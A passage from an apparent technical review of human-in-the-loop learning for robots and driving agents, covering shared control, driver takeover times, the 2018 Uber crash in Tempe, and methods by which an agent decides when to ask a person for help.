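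In the corridor, the trained robot passed 85% of static obstacles and 90% of walking people, and succeeded in every emergency stop. A policy cloned from a similar amount of human data managed 50%, 45% and 60%, respectively. The legged robot followed its target in all trials, including on sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated. The cloned policy always failed on those turns.

Each of these figures comes from 20 trials, and even 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A small robot is also easier to supervise than a fast car, because the supervisor can let it get close to a wall before taking over, which would be too late in the car.

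### Sharing the controls

In all the methods so far, either the person or the agent is in control at any moment. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, mix the two during an intervention:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × agent's action

Fixing α at 0.5 would be dangerous in a car. If the person brakes at 6 m/s² while the agent accelerates at 2 m/s², the car brakes at only 2 m/s². Smith and colleagues instead recalculate α at every step. It falls when the two actions differ, when the state is unlike the training data, or when the person pushes the controls hard. A full push soon gives the person almost complete control. With this method, a simulated robot arm took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds for ordinary takeover and 1.15 seconds with α fixed at 0.5.

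They tested the method on a real robot arm. After five rounds of corrections, the arm put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% after training with HG-DAgger. It scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the differences are six and seven attempts, but the blended method was ahead in every round. Two of the researchers supplied these corrections. In a separate study, 14 novices finished the tasks faster with blending, but the policies trained on their corrections improved less.

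This seems to contradict Kelly and colleagues, who argued that people demonstrate best with uninterrupted control. But DAgger switches control at random from step to step, while the blend changes gradually and in response to the person. With blending, transitions into and out of corrections were 57% smoother than with HG-DAgger, and the corrected movements stayed closer to the arm's training data. There is also time to work out a movement jointly with an arm that is scooping almonds, but not with a car that is about to hit something. Smith and colleagues did not test blending in driving.

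### Takeovers on public roads

Drivers of cars already on the road take over when the software makes a mistake, so takeovers can be recorded without running an experiment. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected such recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before a takeover to 30 seconds after it. They had 11,162 recordings after removing faulty data. Before this filtering, about 36% of the takeovers involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles, so many of them were probably about a missed turn rather than an imminent crash.

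Training an agent to copy the drivers directly has two drawbacks. Some drivers took over too late, so the agent would learn to react late. Others took over even though the software's plan was reasonable, so the agent would learn to avoid a good manoeuvre.

Ren and colleagues deal with late takeovers by moving the correction back in time. For each moment shortly before a takeover, the program creates versions of the recorded drive where the driver responds 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. Suppose a driver going 20 m/s brakes fully 34 m from an obstacle and stops 0.7 m short of it. If the same braking starts one second earlier, the car stops 20.7 m short. If it starts 2.5 seconds earlier, the car stops more than 50 m short, which is needlessly cautious. Some shifted paths also leave the road because the car turns before it reaches the bend.

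The program therefore adds alternatives to the recorded path: the 32 paths that the driving software itself considered, and three random variations of each. A separate neural network, the scorer, rates all the candidates. It learns from normal driving to give high scores to paths close to the recorded one. From the six seconds before each takeover, it learns to score the recorded path lower relative to the alternatives. If the best candidate in that window scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new training target. This replaced about a third of the targets in the window. The researchers then retrained only the part of the driving software that plans the path.

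They tested the retrained software in scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings, with camera images and laser readings that adjust as the simulated car moves. The original software passed 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes. Direct imitation of the drivers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%, reducing the original's 171 failures to 108. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original software braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained version braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

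The gain depended heavily on the settings. With three time shifts instead of five, success was only 75.9%, and with five random variations per path instead of three, it was 78.6%. Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same set of test scenes, so the best figure may be somewhat too high. The other road users in the scenes followed their recorded movements regardless of what the car did, so the test could not measure whether a driver would have braked for it. The researchers have not yet reported how the retrained software performs on the road.

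## Whether a person can react in time

Li and colleagues' safety proof allows for a supervisor who overlooks some dangers and makes some mistakes, but not for one who needs time. In their formula, the person's action replaces the agent's within the same decision, which in the car means within a tenth of a second. A real supervisor has to see the danger, decide what to do and move a foot to the brake. The claim that a supervisor makes learning safe therefore rests on four premises:

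1. The person is attending when the danger arises.
2. They foresee the danger.
3. They act soon enough.
4. They act well enough to avert it.

The failure of any one of these conditions is enough to cause a crash. Even if each held in 99% of emergencies, independently of the others, the supervisor would fail in about one emergency in 25.

### Reacting before anything has gone wrong

In the car example, the agent drives at 20 m/s toward a stopped vehicle, and full braking has to begin 33.3 m away. Suppose 1.5 seconds pass between the moment the supervisor starts to react and the moment the brakes act. The supervisor must then start reacting at

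20 × 1.5 + 33.3 = 63.3 m.

For a person who was not watching and needs 5 seconds, the figure is 133.3 m.

At 63.3 m, the agent has not yet done anything wrong, since it could coast for another second and a half and still stop in time. An agent that is going to brake at 4 m/s² starts at 50 m, so at 63.3 m it behaves exactly like an agent that will never brake. If the supervisor waits until 50 m to see whether the agent brakes, and it doesn't, the supervisor's braking takes effect with 20 m to go and the car hits the vehicle at 12.6 m/s. To avoid that risk, the supervisor has to take over on every approach. If the agent brakes in time on 99 approaches out of 100, waiting leads to one collision per hundred approaches, while always taking over means 99 unnecessary takeovers for each necessary one and an agent that never finishes an approach by itself.

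An agent that brakes more gently is a little easier to supervise. If it normally brakes at 3 m/s², it starts at 66.7 m, which gives the supervisor 0.17 seconds to notice if it has not started braking.

### How long people take

The 1.5 seconds was only an illustration, and the average time in experiments is longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself while the participant had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, until a request or a critical event made them take over. Takeover time was measured from that request or event until the participant first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest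 came from a test with a 60-second countdown, where participants had no need to hurry.

At 20 m/s, a supervisor who needs 2.72 seconds to react must start reacting 87.7 m from the stopped vehicle. Drivers who had to monitor the road throughout, as a supervisor does, averaged 2.14 seconds and would still have to start 76.1 m away.

Comparisons within the same study show what makes people slower or faster:

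| Difference between conditions | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +26.6 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +23.8 m |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | +9.8 m |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | −10.8 m |
| Receiving a request instead of none | −0.58 s | −11.6 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −20.0 m |

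The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five studies or fewer. The supervisor of a learning agent normally gets no request, so they don't save that time. But they get plenty of practice early on, when the agent makes many mistakes. As the agent improves, takeovers become rarer and harder to anticipate, and the supervisor probably loses some of the benefit.

People also react faster when they have to. The average reaction time was 3.95 seconds in conditions with no urgency and 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or participants had to respond as quickly as possible. The measured times therefore include some delay that people chose.

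Averages can still make takeover look safer than it is. A supervisor who leaves only the average time to react will be late whenever they are slower than average, and Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on these slow cases. They also note that studies left out participants who never reacted, which makes the averages too low. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people may react with less urgency in a simulator because nothing can hurt them.

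It is not extreme to assume that a person who was not watching needs five seconds to react. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise considered a warning less than 7 seconds before the system reaches its limit too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. At 20 m/s, the car would be 140 m from the obstacle with 7 seconds left and 200 m away with 10 seconds left.

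These experiments measure the time until the driver's first input, which may come before the driver understands the situation. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on drivers who have to resume control and distinguishes where drivers are looking, whether they understand what is happening, whether they intend to step in and whether they are capable of driving at that moment. Some of these take longer than others, so a driver can have their hands on the wheel and still not know which lane is open.

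### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and there was no crosswalk where she crossed. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the driving software. The car approached at 45 mph, almost exactly the 20 m/s used in the car example.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

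| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", dropping her earlier positions at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
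| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the software gave no signal when the suppression began, and 1.2 seconds is only about half the average takeover time in experiments with urgent takeovers. The software could not have done much by then either, because it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s².

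The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, long enough for the car to travel 60 m. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven this route 73 times with the software in control, and had received a performance award from Uber.

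The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The 2-second figure counts from when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 74 m before the impact. It looks cautious, because the investigators appear to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. With the car's tested braking of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², the operator would have had about 2.6 seconds after the bend. That is close to the average takeover time, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or at least hit the pedestrian more slowly, as the NTSB concludes. Even with the danger in plain view, though, the operator might have reacted too late to do either.

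The NTSB named the operator's behaviour as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. It cited research on simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one.

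For a learning agent, this means that supervision gets worse as the agent gets better. Experiments such as HACO's do not test this, because the supervisor had little opportunity to stop paying attention. They had one violation every 100 seconds, and the person drove more than a quarter of the time. A nearly trained agent might go for hours without needing anyone.

### What prompts people to step in

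Even a careful supervisor may be looking for the wrong thing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The recordings contain about 200,000 steps, with the person in control for about 40,000 of them. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and judged each action by that policy's value estimates, which are higher the sooner the arm can finish.

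The robot's actions at the moments of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but the value had levelled off or fallen in the steps before. People apparently tolerated individual bad actions and stepped in once the arm had made no progress for a while.

This habit would be dangerous in driving, because a car stalled in its lane is often safe, while a car heading for a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s keeps making progress until it hits. The finding may not carry over to driving, though, because the arm could not hurt anyone. The protocol also had participants intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have produced part of the result. The trend explains only some of the takeovers. A rule based on it identified 61% of the takeover steps in data it had not been fitted to, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were takeover steps.

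Ordinary drivers often step in when there is no danger. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, put 43 regular users of driver assistance in a simulator with a moving platform. The participants drove a winding 4.5 km road several times with a cruise control that chooses its speed from the speed limits and the curves ahead. The system could handle everything on the route, so nobody had to take over. Yet participants were overriding it with a pedal or had changed its set speed for an average of 54.68% of the driving time.

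A second version of the cruise control learned from these corrections, and the figure fell to 22.97%. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so some of the drop may come from drivers getting used to the system. The learning version also copied accidental inputs, and drivers found this hard to undo.

These drivers intervened because of a preference about speed, so an agent that treated each intervention as a sign of danger would have been wrong every time. Ren and colleagues' recordings from public roads are further evidence that a takeover doesn't necessarily signal danger, since over a third of those takeovers involved navigation.

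### Whether the correction helps

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared what the person did with what the robot would have done. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random. 30.1% of whole takeovers left the arm further from finishing the task than before.

The researchers also estimated how many steps the task would need after each action, relative to the best available action. The average was 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for actions in ordinary human demonstrations, so people were considerably worse at correcting the robot than at showing it the task.

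These numbers probably overstate the problem for driving. The participants controlled the arm with a special mouse that allowed only a limited set of movements, and braking is a much simpler correction. The value estimates may also underrate a person who solves the task differently, for example by grasping the object from the other side. But swerving is harder than braking. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, according to the NTSB, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. Some studies in the takeover review found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

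Experiments that use a program as the supervisor miss most of this. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, most learning methods did well when the corrections were flawless but differed more when the corrections were poorer. Six methods ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress as they did with four real people, but not with one that reacted to individual bad actions. EGPO's results may therefore change if a person replaces its supervisor, which is a trained policy that checks every action.

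### Giving the person more time

One remedy is a screen that shows where the car is heading, as in Cai and colleagues' training method. Their display shows the car's predicted path one second ahead. At 20 m/s, a coasting car's path would turn red only 20 m from the stopped vehicle, but a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react has to start reacting 63.3 m away. The forecast would have to cover at least 3.2 seconds, or 4.2 seconds if the program updates it only once a second. A forecast that long would also turn red for an agent that is about to brake by itself, because it is based on what the agent is doing now. The supervisor would again have to choose between early and late takeovers. Simulating the agent's future decisions would distinguish an agent that is about to brake from one that isn't, provided the program can also predict the traffic.

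Driving more slowly is a more dependable remedy. The table gives the distance at which a supervisor must start to react.

| Speed | Brakes act at once | 1.5 s reaction | 5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | 9.6 m | 27.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 23.3 m | 58.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 63.3 m | 133.3 m |

If a hazard comes into view at 50 m, a supervisor has 0.8 seconds to apply the brakes at 20 m/s and 4.2 seconds at 10 m/s. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it limited its cars to 25 mph (11 m/s). In a simulator, researchers can slow the simulation down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Atari games. An agent trained at low speed has not learned to drive at high speed, so someone will have to supervise that training too.

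Uber also tried to keep its operators attentive. It went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB says the second operator and the camera begin to address the problem. A camera can detect whether someone is facing the road, but Feng argues that a driver who glances at the road may not have understood it.

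The remaining option is to add automatic braking as a backup, so that a program brakes if neither the agent nor the supervisor does. The Volvo in Tempe came with such a system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but an independent research organisation's test with a moving dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably. Uber had solved both technical problems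 by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, and it then kept Volvo's system on while the driving software was in control.

Automatic braking greatly eases the tradeoff between early and late takeovers. In the car example, the braking program does not have to act until 33.3 m. A supervisor can therefore wait until 50 m to see whether the agent brakes, and if neither of them acts in time, the car still stops. But this simple shield protects only against dangers that its designers included and its sensors detect. The supervisor has to handle the other emergencies, which will be rare and therefore hard to stay alert for.

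## How an agent decides to ask for help

The agent itself decides when to ask a person for help, so nobody has to stay alert for a rare emergency. But the agent has to recognise early enough that it needs help, so that the person has time to respond. In the car example, a helper who needs 5 seconds to react must get the request by the time the car is 133.3 m from the stopped vehicle, which is 6.7 seconds before the car would hit it.

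Every request involves two decisions, which Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, write as separate functions. The first is when to hand over. It can use only the state and the agent's proposed action, because the helper is not yet involved. The second is when to take control back, and this one can also use what the helper is doing. Many methods return control once the two actions are close:

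‖agent's action − helper's action‖² ≤ ε

If ε = 1 and the helper is braking at 4 m/s², an agent that would brake at 3.5 m/s² gets control back because the squared difference is 0.25. An agent that would coast does not get control back, because the squared difference is 16.

The simplest rule is to ask for help whenever the best available action has a value below some threshold. Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with a program as the expert. The agent asked constantly at first and then less, and it did about as well as an agent whose expert moved on a fixed schedule. Too much help slowed learning. An agent whose expert took every second turn needed 3,000 episodes to find the best solution, compared with 1,000 for an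 agent on its own. This was partly because the expert kept the agent away from states it still had to learn about.

This rule would not protect the car, because an agent that has never crashed may give a high rating to accelerating toward the stopped vehicle and so never ask for help.

### Disagreement between copies of the policy

Another approach is to train several copies of the policy and ask when their proposals differ, much as the uncertainty-aware filter for the robot arm compared several predictions of an outcome. *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the rule in a compact form. For K copies proposing the actions a₁ to a_K,

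ā = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

σ = √( [ (a₁ − ā)² + … + (a_K − ā)² ] / K )

and the agent asks when σ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose five copies propose braking at 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3 m/s². The average is 2.5 and σ is 0.45. In front of an overturned trailer, the same copies might propose accelerating at 1, coasting, and braking at 2, 4 and 5. The average is nearly the same, at 2, but σ is 2.3. If the threshold for σ is 1, the agent asks for help only in the second case.

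Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, introduced this rule with ten neural networks and called the variance of the networks' proposed actions "doubt". Their full method also requires the agent's action to be close to the expert's. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, used closeness alone. Menda and colleagues argue that a single limit on the difference between the two actions is too strict on open ground and too loose near a wall. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule alone trained a better policy than the closeness rule alone for the same loss of safety, and the two together did better still.

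The closeness rule, however, needs the expert's action at every step where the agent might act. A program can easily supply this, but a person who is busy elsewhere cannot, so only the doubt rule can serve as a request for help.

Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts avoid states close to failure, so a state unlike those in the experts' demonstrations is more likely to be close to failure. Treating an agent's doubt as a sign of danger depends on this assumption. It is plausible on average, but a newly built, empty road is harmless despite being unfamiliar, and overtaking a cyclist can go wrong even when the situation is familiar.

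### Uncertainty is not danger

Suppose an agent passes through 10,000 states, of which 20 are dangerous. Under its rule, it asks for help in 90% of the dangerous states and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is uncertain and asks | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Agent is confident and continues | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The rule is right in 95% of states, but the helper is needed in only 18 of the 517 requests, or about one in 29. An agent making ten decisions a second would go through the 10,000 states in less than 17 minutes and ask for help about every two seconds. Uncertain states often follow one another, so some requests would merge, but most would still be unnecessary. For half of the requests to be needed, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.18%.

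With a higher threshold, the agent raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous states. If the false alarm rate fell to 1% and the agent caught 60% of the dangerous states, it would ask for help 112 times and miss 8 dangerous states instead of 2.

In the 499 harmless states, the agent is uncertain but not in danger. More training data would make many of these states familiar and so remove some false alarms. The two missed states are dangerous, but the agent is not uncertain in them. If none of the demonstrations contains a stopped vehicle, all five copies may propose accelerating at 2 m/s² toward one. Then σ is 0 and the agent does not ask for help, and adding more demonstrations without stopped vehicles would not change this.

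Measuring a different kind of uncertainty can help an agent judge danger more closely. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether the driver ahead will brake, and remains however much the agent learns. The agent asks an expert for advice when either exceeds a threshold that adapts during training.

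In the driving simulator CARLA, the best version raised the success rate by 5–7% over the same kind of learning without advice, at every traffic density. It used conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. A plain measure of spread would miss a crash that is certain to happen, because the spread would be zero. After training, aleatoric uncertainty also worked as a safety check in dense traffic.

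To keep the agent from depending on advice, the method alternates between a set period of following the expert and a cooldown in which the agent cannot ask for help. This gives the agent coherent stretches of driving to learn from, but a car needs other protection if danger appears during the cooldown.

### Novelty and risk under a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a separate estimate of risk because some familiar situations leave little room for error. The paper's example is a robot moving a fork toward a person's mouth. The robot may have seen this many times, and the copies of its policy may agree, but a small mistake still matters. But a large difference from the expert's action may be harmless while the arm is moving through empty space.

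Their method measures novelty by the variance between copies of the policy, as before. For risk, it trains a value function Q_G that estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal if the agent carries on alone:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a)

The agent hands over if

novelty(s) > δ_h or risk(s, a) > β_h

and takes control back only if

‖agent's action − helper's action‖² < δ_r and risk(s, a) < β_r.

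The user sets a budget, for example 1% of time steps, and the program derives the thresholds from the states the agent has visited. With a 1% budget, δ_h and β_h are the 99th percentiles of novelty and risk. The threshold for returning control, β_r, is the median risk. A helper therefore keeps control until the current state looks safer than half of the states the agent has visited, which stops control from switching back and forth.

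Frequent switching is costly because the helper has to stop other work and understand the situation each time. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the helper as

burden = number of handovers × (time lost per handover + helper's actions per handover).

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method began with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps:

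| Method | Who decides | Handovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Agent | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Agent | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that returns control to the agent less readily. ThriftyDAgger's handovers lasted about 50 steps on average and SafeDAgger's about 5, so by the burden formula ThriftyDAgger burdens the helper less only if each handover takes up more than about 8 steps of lost time. ThriftyDAgger also collected twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. But both of its criteria mattered, since removing either novelty or risk lowered success to 49%.

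When helpers were available after training, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. Ten people also supervised three simulated arms at once. The arms completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when the participants had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to step in.

The budget limits how often the agent asks, regardless of how many states are dangerous. In the detection example, a 1% budget for a single criterion allows 100 requests. An agent that ranked every state perfectly by danger would catch all 20 dangerous states but also ask 80 times unnecessarily. With a 0.1% budget, it could ask only 10 times and would miss at least 10 dangerous states. The ring-threading agent handed over control in 1.15% of steps because of novelty and in 0.79% because of risk, a total of almost twice the nominal 1%. *Physical AI* adds that such requests are only as good as the estimates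 they are based on.

"Risk" here also means the risk of not finishing the task, so a car stuck behind a delivery van may be at high risk but in no danger. Discounting distorts the measure further by raising the risk when the goal is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to reach its goal in 100 steps has a Q_G of 0.37 and therefore a risk of 0.63.

### Asking once the agent is stuck

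Some methods detect a specific kind of trouble, such as a state the agent cannot leave by itself. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot may knock an object off a table and out of its reach. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, meaning the agent can still return from it to the kind of state where it started. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the environment.

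PAINT also needs labels for the states since the last reset, but the person has to label only a few of them. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible, so the program can find the first irreversible state by binary search. The person labels the middle state, the program discards the half of the recording whose labels are now known, and the process repeats on the other half. For 25,000 states, this takes about 15 labels.

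The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states. It treats each one as if, once there, it would forever receive a reward slightly below the lowest ordinary reward. If the lowest ordinary reward is 0, the penalty is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of such a state is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

In 3 million steps, PAINT requested 80 resets in a task where a robot arm moves a mug and 124 in one where it inserts a peg. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. PAINT needed about 750 resets for a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, roughly as many as a method that received a label at every step.

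PAINT would ask for help far too late in a car. At 20 m/s, the state becomes irreversible 33.3 m from the stopped vehicle, after which no helper can prevent the crash. In the robot tasks, the person only had to pick up an object or turn the robot over, and the delay wasted some time. A driving agent would have to predict irreversibility several seconds ahead.

Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, classifier errors could greatly delay the next request. In a maze, the classifier made the opposite mistake and marked every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could have left. This did no harm there and kept the agent from exploring useless areas. However, a driving agent with such a classifier would ask for help on every unfamiliar side street.

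### When several actions look plausible

An agent may also need help because its instructions are unclear. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the robot may have no trouble moving either, but the metal one could cause a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, address such cases for robots that use a large language model to plan. Their method, KnowNo, works in four steps:

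1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1, based on the probability it assigns to that answer.
3. The program keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold, as it did for the warning system trained on 25 stopped runs. The researchers collect N example scenes with known correct answers and compute 1 minus the score of the correct answer in each. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, they sort these numbers from smallest to largest and call the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, q. The program then keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.

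With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the position is 401 × 0.85, rounded up to 341. Suppose the 341st number is 0.7, so that the threshold is 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.8 and 0.15, it uses the plastic bowl without asking. (The researchers used a slightly stricter position, so that one set of examples would serve for many new scenes.)

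In tests on a real kitchen robot with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62%. A simpler rule also reached 87% but asked for help in 81% of cases. When Ren and colleagues used a weaker language model in simulation, the success rate stayed at 87% because the threshold led the robot to ask more often, in 86% of cases.

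The target applies only to the plan. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that new scenes resemble the examples, and that the helper answers correctly. It further assumes that the situation won't change much while the robot waits for an answer. This is reasonable for a bowl on a counter, but a car at 20 m/s covers 100 m in the 5 seconds its helper might need.

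### Learning where a supervisor would step in

Cai and colleagues, who also applied each human correction to predicted states, developed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which uses corrections to learn when to ask for help. They motivate it with an example from the MetaDrive driving simulator, in which the car ahead of a half-trained agent suddenly turns right. The supervisor sees that a collision is likely and wants to take over. But a rule that asks for help when copies of the policy disagree does not trigger a request, because the copies agree on the same wrong action. Training has not made them differ in this state, so the agent is confident. Later, a well-trained agent enters a curve that it can handle, and the same rule triggers a request that the supervisor considers unnecessary.

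AIM trains a value function, Q_I(s, a), that is meant to be high where a supervisor would step in. The training data are states in which the expert drove. For each one, the program sets two targets:

Q_I(s, expert's action) → −1

Q_I(s, agent's action) → +1, if ‖agent's action − expert's action‖² > ε

If the two actions are close, the program sets no second target. Suppose the expert braked at 5 m/s² when the car ahead turned. As long as the agent would accelerate in that situation, its action has a target of +1, no matter how often it has seen such states or how closely its copies agree. Once the agent has learned to brake like the expert, its action gets a value close to −1.

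These targets cover only states in which the expert drove, and a request at that moment may come too late. AIM therefore also pulls the value of each executed action toward the discounted value of the next state:

Q_I(s, a) → γ × max over a′ of Q_I(s′, a′)

The agent can therefore ask for help before the supervisor would have intervened. With γ = 0.99, a value of 1 is still about 0.61 fifty steps earlier. In the car, a helper with a 5-second reaction time would need those fifty steps of notice. The estimates are cautious because the formula takes the maximum over all possible next actions, so they reflect the worst thing the agent could do next, even if it would not do it.

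The agent asks for help when Q_I(s, a) exceeds a threshold β. The program sets β to the 95th percentile of Q_I over the states the agent has driven through, using the actions it would take there now. The agent takes back control when its action is close to the expert's.

AIM first needs corrections to learn from, so it begins with a human-gated phase of one or two drives, in which the expert watches throughout and decides when to take over. This phase is short, but it comes at the most dangerous time, when the agent has learned the least.

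Cai and colleagues report that the agent asks for help less as it improves, and they attribute this to falling values of Q_I. Falling values cannot fully explain the change, because β is a percentile of those values and falls with them. If new states resembled the old ones, about 5% of their values would always exceed β. The agent probably also asks less because it returns control sooner as its actions approach the expert's, and because the states it now reaches have lower Q_I values than those it reached early on, when it drove badly.

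The main experiment gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time in MetaDrive. For methods in which the agent asks for help, only the steps that the expert drove count toward this limit. For HG-DAgger and Proxy Value Propagation, the steps that the expert spent watching also count.

| Method | Who decides | Steps driven by the expert | All training steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
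| HG-DAgger | Supervisor | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Supervisor | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of drives, so AIM's agent nearly matched it. AIM also beat ThriftyDAgger in a grid world with four rooms, by 63% to 42%, using 400 expert steps instead of 2,000. In a simplified driving scene, AIM's agent asked for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger's also asked on stretches of road it had seen many times.

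AIM needed to spread the signal to earlier states. Without that step, its success in MetaDrive fell to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. It is less clear how much of AIM's advantage over the human-gated methods would remain in practice. AIM's agent drove almost four times as many steps as theirs. That comparison is fair if an hour of watching counts as much as an hour of driving, but the extra steps put an unsupervised learner in more traffic. Each result also averages the best performance from five training runs, which tends to overstate how well every method in the table performs.

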